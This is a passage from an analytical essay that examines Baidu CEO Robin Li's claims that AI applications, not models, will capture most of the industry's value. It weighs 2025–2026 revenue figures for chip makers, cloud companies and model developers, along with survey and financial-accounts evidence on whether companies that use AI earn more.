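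Li returned to the subject on 25 April 2025 at Baidu Create, Baidu's developer conference, in Wuhan. "There will be lots of models," he said, "but it's the apps that will rule," according to TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025). He added that chips and models, however advanced, have no value without applications.

He was much less generous to DeepSeek than he had been in February. He credited it with advancing AI applications, but said it was slow and expensive by Chinese standards, made things up too often, and handled only text, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* (2025). Baidu was launching two models that day priced well below DeepSeek's, so his remarks were partly a sales pitch. He said lower prices would let developers focus on making interesting and useful applications instead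 of worrying about model costs, as Jiang reports in *Baidu offers new AI models with enhanced features*.

ERNIE 4.5 Turbo cost RMB0.8 per million tokens read and RMB3.2 per million written. At those prices, the invoice check would cost the agent's developer about RMB0.02 in tokens instead of RMB0.05. If customers still paid RMB0.50, the developer would keep the saving of about RMB0.03.

But Li warned the same audience of a danger to applications. A better model makes new products possible, but can also make an existing product unnecessary by doing the whole job itself. Over a hundred model launches and updates in six months had left developers afraid that their work would soon be obsolete. If the next model can open the furniture maker's accounting system and compare the invoice with the order on its own, the agent's developer has little left to sell. He advised developers to choose the right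 use and the right model, and to learn a little fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. That may not save a product whose only advantage is making up for a weakness in today's models.

Li spoke to TIME in November 2025, at the next Baidu World, and the magazine published the interview on 25 January 2026 (Campbell, *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*). He recalled telling people in early 2023, when everyone was watching ERNIE Bot, "Don't focus on models; focus on applications." He expected only a few foundation models to survive, as only a few systems had on the desktop and mobile internet. He thought many companies would succeed with very different kinds of applications.

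He also told Campbell that Baidu therefore starts from the products it cares about, such as search or the digital humans that sell goods in live video, and trains ERNIE in the skills they need. For instance, digital humans need persuasive scripts, so Baidu trained ERNIE to write well. Li doubted that any model could be the best at everything, and admitted that Baidu probably couldn't match what Google and OpenAI spend on training. Because Baidu expects to be outspent, putting applications first is a sensible plan for it, whether or not it is for the industry as a whole.

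Looking back, Li said that foundation models were the main theme of 2023 and 2024, and that applications had begun to create value in all kinds of settings over the past six months or so. He had announced applications' shining moment a year earlier. He was probably right about the shift to applications, but somewhat early in announcing it.

| Date | Occasion | Duplication | Dependence | Earnings |
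|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Baidu's cloud conference | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| November 2023 | X-Lake Forum, Shenzhen | Yes | No | Partly |
| April 2024 | Speech to Baidu staff | No | No | Partly |
| July 2024 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Baidu World | No | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Call with analysts | No | Yes | No |
| April 2025 | Baidu Create, Wuhan | No | Yes | Partly |
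| November 2025 | TIME interview | No | No | Partly |

"Partly" marks statements that suggest a claim without fully making it. In these statements, Li stops complaining about waste after July 2024. By April 2025 he was treating "lots of models" as a given, and in the TIME interview he expected the market to reduce their number by itself. DeepSeek may have contributed to this change, since it would have been awkward for Li to complain about surplus models after one of them had changed Baidu's policy.

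Li doesn't plainly make the earnings claim in any of these statements. "The apps that will rule" comes closest, but "rule" could mean several things. A prediction that many application companies and few model companies will succeed is only about the number of winners, and those few model companies could still earn more than all the application companies. Li went further in a speech at Baidu World that November, when he described a healthy AI industry as an inverted pyramid.

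### A view that suited Baidu

As Confino's headline points out, Baidu had released its own model, ERNIE 4.0, a month before the X-Lake speech, in which Li told the rest of China to stop building models. Li also wanted applications to be built on Baidu's model. In September 2023 he said he hoped entrepreneurs would create "hit apps" with it, according to TechNode's *Baidu to release new version of its large language model* (2023), and more than 10,000 companies were already using Qianfan every month.

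The comparison with operating systems also served Baidu's commercial interests. If the industry needed only a few models, ERNIE was an obvious candidate to be one of them, and each company that gave up training its own would become a possible customer. Fewer buyers would compete with Baidu for scarce chips. An industrial policy that favoured applications would have hindered new rivals, while Baidu had already paid for its model. Li continued to develop ERNIE after making the comparison.

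Baidu's commercial interest gave Li a reason to say these things whether or not they were true, so his saying them is weak evidence. He may still be right, and the reasons he gave have to be judged separately. Some of them had support from elsewhere. Confino reports that analysts were tiring of China's competing models, which they thought too much alike, and that a Tencent executive had also spoken of a war of a hundred models.

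Of the three claims, Baidu's interest is strongest in the one about duplication, because Baidu gained directly if others stopped. It is weaker in the claim about dependence, which most model developers would accept in some form. The earnings claim could also serve Baidu, even though Li was telling people that his company's main AI product would not earn the most. A platform owner needs developers, and promising them the larger share of the money is a good way to attract them.

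### How the 2023 advice turned out

The start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot were both less than a year old when Li spoke at the X-Lake Forum. By his account, they should have been building applications on someone else's model. Alibaba was much richer, but it was also developing the kind of models Baidu already had.

All three carried on, and by early 2025 each was ahead of Baidu in some way. Chatbots from Moonshot and ByteDance had become more popular than ERNIE Bot, and developers worldwide paid more attention to Alibaba's open Qwen models and then to DeepSeek's, according to Fortune (2025). Baidu added DeepSeek's R1 model to its search engine. Apple needed a Chinese partner for the iPhone's AI features and reportedly had trouble getting Baidu's model to work well enough. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that his company was working with Apple, according to another Fortune (2025)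 article.

Li's forecast about closed models held up less well than his advice. In April 2024 he expected closed models to stay ahead permanently, but nine months later R1, an open model, rivalled the best of them.

The successes don't show that building a model was a good bet for the average company. If five of the 238 models Li counted had paid off, which may be too high, a typical developer had about a 2% chance of success. The companies that failed attracted less notice than DeepSeek, and a city government that bought chips to train its own model from scratch probably did waste its money. A company can also lead in users or reputation while losing money.

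The examples of Moonshot and ByteDance also support Li's argument to some extent, because people know both companies for their chatbots, which are applications. But both, like Baidu, built the model and the product together instead of choosing between them. DeepSeek fits his argument less well, since it became famous for the quality and low cost of its models, and its chatbot was fairly plain.

All this duplication could have lost money for the average model developer and still benefited China as a whole. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 238 models cost RMB100 million, for a total of RMB23.8 billion, and that all but five were useless. The spending would still have been worthwhile if those five saved Chinese developers and their customers more than RMB23.8 billion, for instance by forcing prices down. Nobody could have funded only the useful five, because nobody knew in advance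 which they would be.

Li's advice was probably good for most of the companies that heard it, but it would probably have hurt the industry if everyone had followed it. A start-up with little money and no new idea about how to train a model was better off building something else. But if DeepSeek had followed the advice, Baidu would have had no R1 to put in its search engine, and less reason to open ERNIE to the developers whose applications Li wanted.

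## Whether most of AI's value belongs to applications

At Baidu World on 13 November 2025, Li came closer than before to claiming that applications will earn more than models. He said the AI industry had looked like a pyramid, with chips at the bottom taking most of the value, models less, and applications least. He called this "extremely unhealthy and unsustainable" (NetEase's translation) and said it was why the market suspected a bubble.

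Li said the pyramid was now turning upside down. In a healthy industry, he said, models should produce ten times as much value as chip makers earn, and applications a hundred times as much. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported these ratios, and *Robin Li talks about the controversy of the AI bubble* (gmt8press, 2025) includes an English version of its report.

### The two pyramids in numbers

Li's ratios describe only the healthy industry. These reports and Fan's mention only that returns in the unhealthy one shrink at each step up. The table assumes that the unhealthy industry has the same ratios in reverse.

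| Industry | Chips (RMB billion) | Models | Applications | Applications' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Healthy | 1 | 10 | 100 | 90% |

The healthy ratios can't describe any existing industry. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. A hundred times that is nearly $11 trillion a quarter, or $43 trillion a year, more than a third of world output. AI applications don't sell nearly that much, and it is hard to believe that they are worth that much to their users either.

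An industry can be healthy without such ratios. Suppose a customer pays RMB100 for an AI product. Its developer pays a model provider RMB40, the model provider pays a cloud operator RMB25, and the cloud operator spends RMB15 of that on chips. Application revenue is then less than seven times chip revenue, but every company in the chain can make a profit if its other costs are low enough.

Revenue has to grow towards the top of a chain like this, because each company pays the one below it out of its own sales. It can shrink towards the top only while someone else, such as investors or a profitable advertising business, makes up the difference. Li was therefore right that the old pyramid could not last, at least if he meant revenue. But the company with the highest revenue may not make the most profit. In the example, that company is the developer, and it would make no profit if it spent RMB60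 on staff and advertising.

### Creating value, capturing it and keeping it

Li also compares what chip makers earn with the value applications create, which are different quantities. NetEase reports him saying that chips capture most of the revenue while applications generate the actual value, and both can be true.

Suppose the furniture maker pays a clerk RMB3 for the time it takes to check one invoice by hand. An agent that does the job equally well creates RMB3 of value. Its developer captures the part of that value that the furniture maker pays for the agent, and its profit is what remains after paying for staff and computing.

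Who ends up with the RMB3 depends on what is hard to get. Suppose the developer uses a free open model and has its own costs of RMB0.20 per invoice, and the computing costs RMB0.10 to supply. That leaves RMB2.70 in profit.

If dozens of developers sell much the same agent, but there are only enough chips to check half the invoices companies want checked, the developers will bid against each other for computing. They can keep bidding until computing costs them RMB2.80 per invoice, because they can still charge RMB3. Nearly all the RMB2.70 then goes to whoever controls the chips. If chips become plentiful, competition pushes the price of a check down to about RMB0.30, and the furniture maker saves the RMB2.70 instead. The developer gets rich only if chips are plentiful and it has no real competitors, perhaps because its agent is the only one that works with a popular accounting system.

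| Case | Price of a check (RMB) | Customer's gain | Developer's profit | Profit on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, many developers | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Plentiful chips, many developers | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Plentiful chips, one developer | 3.00 | 0 | 2.70 | 0 |

The agent does the same work every time. One could say it creates the whole RMB3, as Li says of applications, but it can't run without a chip, so one could say the same of the chip. Since neither is useful without the other, nobody can say how much of the RMB3 each creates.

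In Shenzhen, Li said that value ultimately needs to be captured at the application layer, according to AsiaOne. This claim about who gets the money is in tension with his warning that companies using AI must earn more from it, because in the example, every yuan the developer keeps is one that the furniture maker doesn't. Li may be counting the companies that use applications as part of the application layer. The two statements would then agree, but the layer could capture a lot of value even if most application developers went out of business.

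The example suggests another reason adopters might see no gain. When chips are scarce, the furniture maker pays RMB3 for a check that saves it RMB3, so its profit doesn't change, even though the agent works perfectly and the owner chose a sensible use for it. Li's advice to find better uses would not help much, because other buyers would bid for the same chips.

### What each layer earned in 2026

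The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 seem to fit the scarce-chips case better than any other in the table. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. It expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

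Capital spending is one useful figure for the cloud layer. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts third-quarter capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. These figures measure spending, not income, and cover land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. They also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

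The money coming in is harder to measure, because cloud revenue includes ordinary work such as hosting websites. A large customer's spending gives some idea of the AI part. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026, and more than half went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That is over $17 billion from one customer for what the lower layers sell. Smaller suppliers have grown fast too. Baidu's revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026).

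Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion. That is about three quarters of its revenue for all of 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

| Company | What the figure counts | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
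|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue | 107.6 | 77.5 (whole company) |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Capital spending of all kinds | Over 210 | Not comparable |
| Anthropic | All revenue, from models and applications | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | All revenue, from models and applications | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some of the same money more than once. In the chain where the customer paid RMB100, the four companies' revenues add up to RMB180. The same happens on a much larger scale when Google buys equipment for a data centre and rents it to Anthropic. The purchase counts as capital spending for Google and revenue for its suppliers. The rent is revenue for Google and an expense for Anthropic, which tries to recover it from customers, some of whom sell applications of their own. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating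 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business.

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure revenue differently. Anthropic counts what its cloud partners sell, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. Some of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from accounting, though probably not most of it.

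The table has no row for applications because part of their revenue is already in the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest is spread across thousands of companies. If a software company adds an agent to its accounting program and raises the subscription price by 10%, its accounts may not show how much it earned from AI. The size of the application layer also depends on what counts. It is probably much smaller than the model layer if only new products from companies without their own model count, but it is already enormous if it includes advertisements beside AI-written search results, since search advertising was a huge business before AI was added.

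Customer spending on models still looks small beside the spending on data centres. If the four large companies' $730 billion for 2026 all went on equipment that lasts five years, it would add $146 billion a year to their depreciation. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year in the third quarter. The comparison is too harsh on the industry, because buildings last longer than five years and the four companies use many of the machines for their own search engines, advertising and shops. But the $146 billion covers only one year's spending and leaves out electricity.

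### Was the pyramid turning over?

In November 2025 Li said the industry was already moving towards the healthy form. A year later he said applications had spread less than expected. Both statements can be true if the industry was moving in that direction more slowly than people had hoped.

Li's evidence in 2025 was mostly technical. He said that models had moved beyond chatbots over the previous year, and mentioned digital humans, coding agents and systems that search for the best solution to a problem. Such progress makes new applications possible, but it doesn't show that anyone is earning money from them. The lack of earnings was what disappointed him in 2026.

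He had also attached a condition in 2025. Huanqiu quotes him as saying that intelligence stops being a cost and becomes productivity once AI is a native capability, meaning part of how a company or person works. In Shenzhen he made this condition more explicit, saying that companies need organisational ability as well as applications, according to 凤凰网. So he could say that the applications had arrived on time but their users had been slow to adapt. But this weakens the pyramid, which gave applications the largest share of the value without mentioning that companies might have to reorganise first.

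The revenue figures suggest that the pyramid has changed shape, but not in the part that matters most to Li's argument. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI together took in around $5 billion, a little under a tenth as much. That is close to the reverse of the ratio in Li's healthy pyramid. By the third quarter of 2026, the two companies were taking in $27 billion, a quarter as much as Nvidia. Two American companies aren't the whole model layer, but a change that large probably means that models have gained on chips.

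The ratio improved over the year, but the gap in dollars widened from about $46 billion to about $81 billion, which would have made anyone paying for the chips more worried. Profit did not move towards the top either. Nvidia's operating profit more than doubled, from $36 billion to $77.5 billion, and the two model companies still lost money.

### Model companies that earn a lot

Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a quarter is the clearest evidence against the claim that applications will earn more than models. It also contradicts Li's comparison with operating systems, if he meant that models would be a modest business underneath a much bigger one.

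An easy reply is that revenue isn't profit, and OpenAI's results support it. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. That was down from about $2.50 in the second quarter, but the loss grew.

The reply works less well for Anthropic, whose operating loss was only $567 million after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, on the company's preferred measure, which also leaves out employees' pay in shares. That pay is a cost to shareholders, so the measure overstates profitability, but it is still hard to argue that nobody can make money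 from models.

Li's case is somewhat stronger on prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second quarter and the third. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively. If competition keeps pushing down the price of tokens, companies that buy them will keep more of what their customers pay, or those customers will pay less. But Anthropic's revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so cheaper tokens have not yet stopped model companies from earning more.

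Li could also point out that most of this revenue is a cost to other businesses. A model company can't keep earning billions from businesses that get nothing in return, so its success still depends on what they do with its model. This supports his claim that models depend on applications, but not the claim that applications earn more than models.

Application companies may overtake model companies later, as Li expects, but the 2026 accounts give no sign that they have done so yet.

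### Where a model ends and an application begins

Some of the model companies' revenue comes from applications. ChatGPT is an application, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in it in February 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that by August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year. Landymore also attributes Anthropic's strength among corporate customers to its coding tools.

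How customers pay doesn't show whether they are buying a model or an application. MarketWatch reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token usage and a smaller part from subscriptions. The token revenue can include applications, because a company can pay by the token for a finished coding agent. OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from enterprises, but an enterprise might buy a chatbot for its staff or raw access to a model for its programmers.

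One could instead subtract the listed price of the tokens used from each payment and credit the rest to the application. Suppose a programmer pays RMB200 a month for a coding agent and uses tokens that would cost RMB120 at the model's listed price. The application then accounts for RMB80. But if a heavier user pays the same RMB200 and uses RMB300 worth of tokens, the application's share is minus RMB100, and the company is in effect selling its model at a discount.

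If model companies earn much of their money by selling chatbots and coding agents, then people do pay mainly for finished products, as Li has said since 2023. But the blurred boundary between models and applications also weakens his advice to leave models alone. OpenAI and Anthropic can change the model and the product together. A developer that rents its model can't, and it has to buy from companies that may be its competitors. If the most successful applications come from companies with their own models, those that follow Li's advice may be left with the less profitable products.

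The earnings claim is hard to test without first deciding whether ChatGPT counts as an application or a model. Applications look weak if it counts as a model, but if it counts as an application, much of OpenAI's revenue moves up a layer and Li's pyramid looks healthier, even though total earnings haven't changed. For a company choosing what to build, it is more useful to know how much a developer can earn without owning a model, and Li's pyramid doesn't separate those earnings from the rest.

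### What the shortage of computing shows

Li warned of a bubble on the same day that he described computing as scarce worldwide. If the danger is that the industry has built too much, a shortage looks like strong evidence against it, and there were many other signs of a shortage. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts.

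The shortage is good evidence that there was no general glut in 2026. It is weaker evidence that there won't be one in 2028, because it shows what buyers will pay now, and what they buy may never earn the money back.

Some companies that buy computing pay for it partly with investors' money. OpenAI's revenue from customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter, which means that much of the computing it used depended on investors' expectations. If investors became less patient, OpenAI would have to rent fewer machines, cut other costs or raise prices, even if its customers were just as satisfied.

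Spending by Anthropic's customers is more encouraging. According to Rijo, customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it by September 2026, and about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Companies don't usually increase their spending that much on something they consider useless. But a department can find a coding agent useful long before the company knows whether it has raised profit. Surveys of companies that use AI are a better test of its effect on profit than their suppliers' sales.

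High computing prices can even be why buyers don't profit, as in the furniture maker's case. Something similar may have happened to Anthropic. Suppose the computing it bought at short notice for $5 billion would have cost a third less under long-term contracts. Anthropic would then have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion instead of a $567 million loss, and the shortage would have moved about $1.7 billion from a model company to the layers below it in a single quarter.

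Anthropic has responded by committing to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with payments running until 2045. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, about a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average roughly $116 billion a year. If revenue doubles once more and then stays level, Anthropic can make these payments but will have little left for anything else. Another doubling seems plausible, since revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year, but Anthropic tells investors that it can't promise any further growth.

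Contracts like these make the shortage hard to interpret. They are evidence of demand today, but they also encourage cloud operators to build for demand in the 2030s that nobody can yet observe. If that demand doesn't appear, Anthropic will owe money for machines it doesn't need, and the cloud operators will depend on its ability to pay.

A glut would still benefit the users of applications. The price of computing would fall, and the furniture maker could get its invoices checked for RMB0.30 instead of RMB3. Chip makers would take a smaller share of the money and users would keep a larger one, which is roughly what Li wanted from his inverted pyramid. The overbuilding he warned about in 2026 might therefore lead to the industry he described in 2025, though whoever had paid for the data centres would bear the loss.

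## Why companies that use AI may not earn more

Li said in Shenzhen that many companies using AI (most, according to some reports) have seen no clear rise in revenue or profit. He gave no figures, but those that others have collected generally support his claim.

### What companies report

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of them credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of organisations using AI across the whole business rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% of respondents said that AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and had brought "significant" value.

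Individual workers felt they had gained much more. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it made them more productive. Respondents also reported savings in single departments. About four in ten of those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there.

These answers are partly guesswork, because company accounts don't list profit from AI separately. Some of the 63% who reported no gain may not have known whether there was one. McKinsey also sells advice on getting more out of AI, so it has an interest in finding that most companies need help.

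For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), economists, several of them at central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 89% said AI had not affected sales per employee at their firm over the past three years. That figure seems to include the 31% of firms that don't use AI. Even if every executive who reported an effect worked at a firm that used AI, at least 84% of the firms using it saw no effect.

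The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. For a furniture maker with sales of RMB50 million, that would mean selling RMB700,000 more with the same staff. A change in the price of timber could easily hide a gain of that size, so some firms that reported no effect may have had a small one.

Official surveys cover many more companies but include fewer questions about money. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey that received about 117,000 responses, from roughly 10% of the businesses asked. Only 18% used AI in a business function, a much smaller share than in the executives' survey. This is probably because the Census Bureau reaches many more small firms and asks about the past two weeks. Bonney and colleagues found that companies using AI more broadly tended to be doing better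 commercially. AI may have helped them, or companies already doing well may have had more money to try it.

Large companies' results look flat as well. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) cites figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, on the large American companies in the S&P 500. Excluding the seven biggest technology companies, their revenue per worker and profit margins haven't risen. Slok concludes that AI has had "zero financial payoff" outside technology, but that goes too far, because nobody knows what margins would have been without AI.

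Li's premise therefore holds up fairly well, at least as a description of what companies notice. The main gap in the evidence is that the economists' surveys cover rich Western countries and Australia, while most of Baidu's customers are in China.

### What the accounts show

Executives may misjudge what AI has done for their companies, so published financial accounts are a useful check. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, examined the accounts of 13,331 listed firms worldwide. They used a language model to search transcripts of investor calls for signs that a company was actually using AI, and counted it as an adopter once it had mentioned such use in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had not adopted AI.

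The table shows how adopters differed from their pairs after adopting, in percentage points. It splits the results at the release of ChatGPT in the fourth quarter of 2022.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue growth | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Yearly employment growth | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Yearly growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (weak evidence) |
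| Profit margin before depreciation | −0.4 (could be chance) | +2.2 (weak evidence) |

Since ChatGPT's release, adopters have stopped falling behind on revenue but haven't clearly pulled ahead. The difference could plausibly be from about −0.9 to +2.4 points. Nearly half of the improvement in revenue per employee comes from slower hiring. AI may not be the cause of the impressive margin figure, because adopters' margins had already begun to differ from those of the companies they were paired with before they adopted AI.

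These results are a little more hopeful than the surveys. They suggest that companies may be starting to gain from AI, mostly by doing the same business with slightly fewer people.

### How workers can gain while profits stay flat

In the best-known study to measure output rather than opinion, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues compared the results of 5,172 customer-support workers before and after their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones about 30% more, according to Caixin's sponsored article. Rice and Guerrini list other experiments with similar results, including one in which people wrote 40% faster and another in which programmers completed 26% more tasks.

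Such gains can have a much smaller effect on the company's profit. Suppose customer support makes up 4% of a company's costs. Workers who solve 15% more problems an hour need 13% fewer hours to solve the same number. If the company cuts their paid hours to match, its total costs fall by about 0.5%. If it keeps everyone on the same hours and no more customers call, its costs rise by the price of the AI.

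One of Baidu's own showcases has the same difficulty. Baidu helped China Southern Power Grid build an agent that works out why a local power line has failed. The Guangxi region had 8,215 lasting faults in 2025, and an expert needed more than an hour to analyse each one. DoNews reports that the agent made this 12 times faster. If each analysis took an hour before, the saving is about 7,500 hours a year, roughly the working time of four people. That is hardly visible in the accounts of a company that supplies power to more than 200 million people, though faster repairs may be worth more than the hours saved. The agent's stated accuracy is only "over 70%", so somebody presumably still has to check its answers.

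Speeding up one stage of work can also create a backlog at the next. Brian Elliott, an adviser at the workplace consultancy Charter, told Peck that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. If a new software feature takes ten days, three of them spent on programming, halving the programming time only cuts the total to eight and a half days.

The furniture maker could lose money on its invoice agent in a simpler way. The agent costs RMB20,000 a year and frees RMB120,000 worth of a clerk's time. If the clerk spends that time on work nobody needs, the company is RMB20,000 a year worse off, even though the clerk is more productive by any ordinary measure.

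### The electric motor and the factory

Li argues that companies have added AI without changing how they work. At Baidu World 2026, he said AI has not brought the expected economic benefits because companies are like factories that bought electric motors without redesigning the factory, Xinhua reports. In Shenzhen, he added that electricity contributed little to GDP until somebody invented the assembly line, according to The Paper.

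The comparison goes back to *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David. Around 1990, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were everywhere. David pointed out that electricity had once disappointed people in the same way.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft under the ceiling, with belts running from the shaft to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

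The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-story factories. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations opened. The assembly line was part of this change, but Li makes it sound like a single invention that everyone was waiting for.

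Some of the evidence on AI fits this history. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. Those at large companies estimated that AI had raised output per worker by about 2.1% that year but revenue by only about 1.0%. At smaller companies, the estimates were 1.7% and 0.5%. The researchers think revenue is probably lagging because companies are still experimenting and learning. Rice and Guerrini similarly interpret their results as a "J-curve", in which a company first loses output while it pays for training, data and new procedures, and gains later.

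AI is unlike the electric motor in other respects. Electricity's effect was delayed partly because few factories had it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1920. AI has spread much faster, though its use is often light. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms already used AI, but the executives surveyed averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

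Factory owners also had good reason to delay redesigning their factories, because it could mean abandoning a building with decades of use left. Most companies subscribe to AI, so they don't have to wait for a building to wear out before changing how they work, though their habits may be just as hard to change.

AI agents are also less consistent than motors. They make mistakes, and each new model makes different ones. A company that reorganises around what this year's model can't do may have to reorganise again next year. Li gave application developers a similar warning in 2025, when he said that the next model might make their products unnecessary.

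The greatest weakness of the comparison with electricity is that people can use it to excuse almost any result. They can credit higher profits to redesign and, if profits don't rise, say that companies haven't redesigned enough. People also remember electricity because it eventually succeeded. David himself warned that such a transition depends on circumstances and may not follow a fixed path.

Even if the comparison with electricity is right, it is no reason to worry less about a bubble. A power station built in 1900 could still be useful when factories caught up, but a server full of AI chips lasts perhaps five years. If companies needed forty years to reorganise, cloud operators would have to buy eight generations of servers before the large gains arrived.

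### Three principles and one Baidu team

Li's equivalent of the redesigned factory is the "intelligent organisation", a company that has rebuilt its jobs, knowledge and procedures around AI agents. At Baidu World he gave three principles for building one.

- **Remove job boundaries.** A company should organise work by task instead of by job, and decide for each task which parts to give to agents and which to people. Li expects most jobs to merge into two kinds: "builders", who make new things, and "sellers", who win other people's trust.
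- **Record tacit knowledge.** Tacit knowledge is what experienced employees know but have never written down. Li wants companies to put it on a shared platform where everyone, including the agents, can use it. He argues that competitors can't copy this or hire it away.
- **Close the loop.** A company should set a measurable goal for each task, compare the result with it, correct the method and try again. Li's formula is "measurable + looping = continuous evolution".

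Baidu's own example is the unit that makes its digital humans. A request for a new feature used to pass through as many as five roles, including product managers, designers, programmers and testers. A TMTPost column reports that the unit merged these jobs into one, called Builder. The unit also built an agent, BiuBiuAgent, that helps one person take a request from the first analysis to the final test.

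The unit then turned what its members learned into "skills", reusable instructions for a type of task. It recorded 130 skills in the third quarter of 2026, along with 729 other pieces of written knowledge. Agents and colleagues can use these on the next request, and the results should show which instructions need changing.

Baidu says a new graduate using the agent delivered a feature in one day that would previously have taken people in five roles at least ten days. In the third quarter the unit completed 564 rounds of product changes, cut its delivery time by 28.8% and raised output per person by 125%.

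The graduate's feat was probably unusual. A DoNews column describes "more than six" requests that one person completed from start to finish. A request may need several rounds of changes, so one can't just divide six by 564, but most of the work evidently still passed between people. The 28.8% figure is a better guide to the team's ordinary speed.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. If the same people handle the same number of requests at a time, and each request takes 28.8% less time, they finish about 40% more. The rest of the 125% must come from something else, such as handling more requests at once, splitting the work into smaller pieces or having fewer people in the unit. These accounts don't define output, so it's impossible to tell which.

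None of them gives the unit's revenue, costs or profit either. A team can release twice as many features without selling more digital humans, and customers may not want all of those features. The same evidence from a customer would fit Li's complaint about gains that don't reach the accounts.

Baidu's company-wide figures have a similar gap. Li said the number of agents active on an average day rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year. The "effective tasks" they completed rose from 84,000 to more than a million a week, so each active agent was doing about 60% more. Baidu also counted 4,300 shared workspaces and more than 20,000 recorded skills. Xinhua presents these numbers as early confirmation of the three principles. They do show that Baidu's employees use agents a great deal. In May 2026, when other companies were ranking staff by the tokens they used, Li proposed counting daily active agents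 as a measure of AI's value. Counting agents that finish tasks comes closer to measuring value than counting tokens does, but a company can still have thousands of busy agents whose work earns it nothing.

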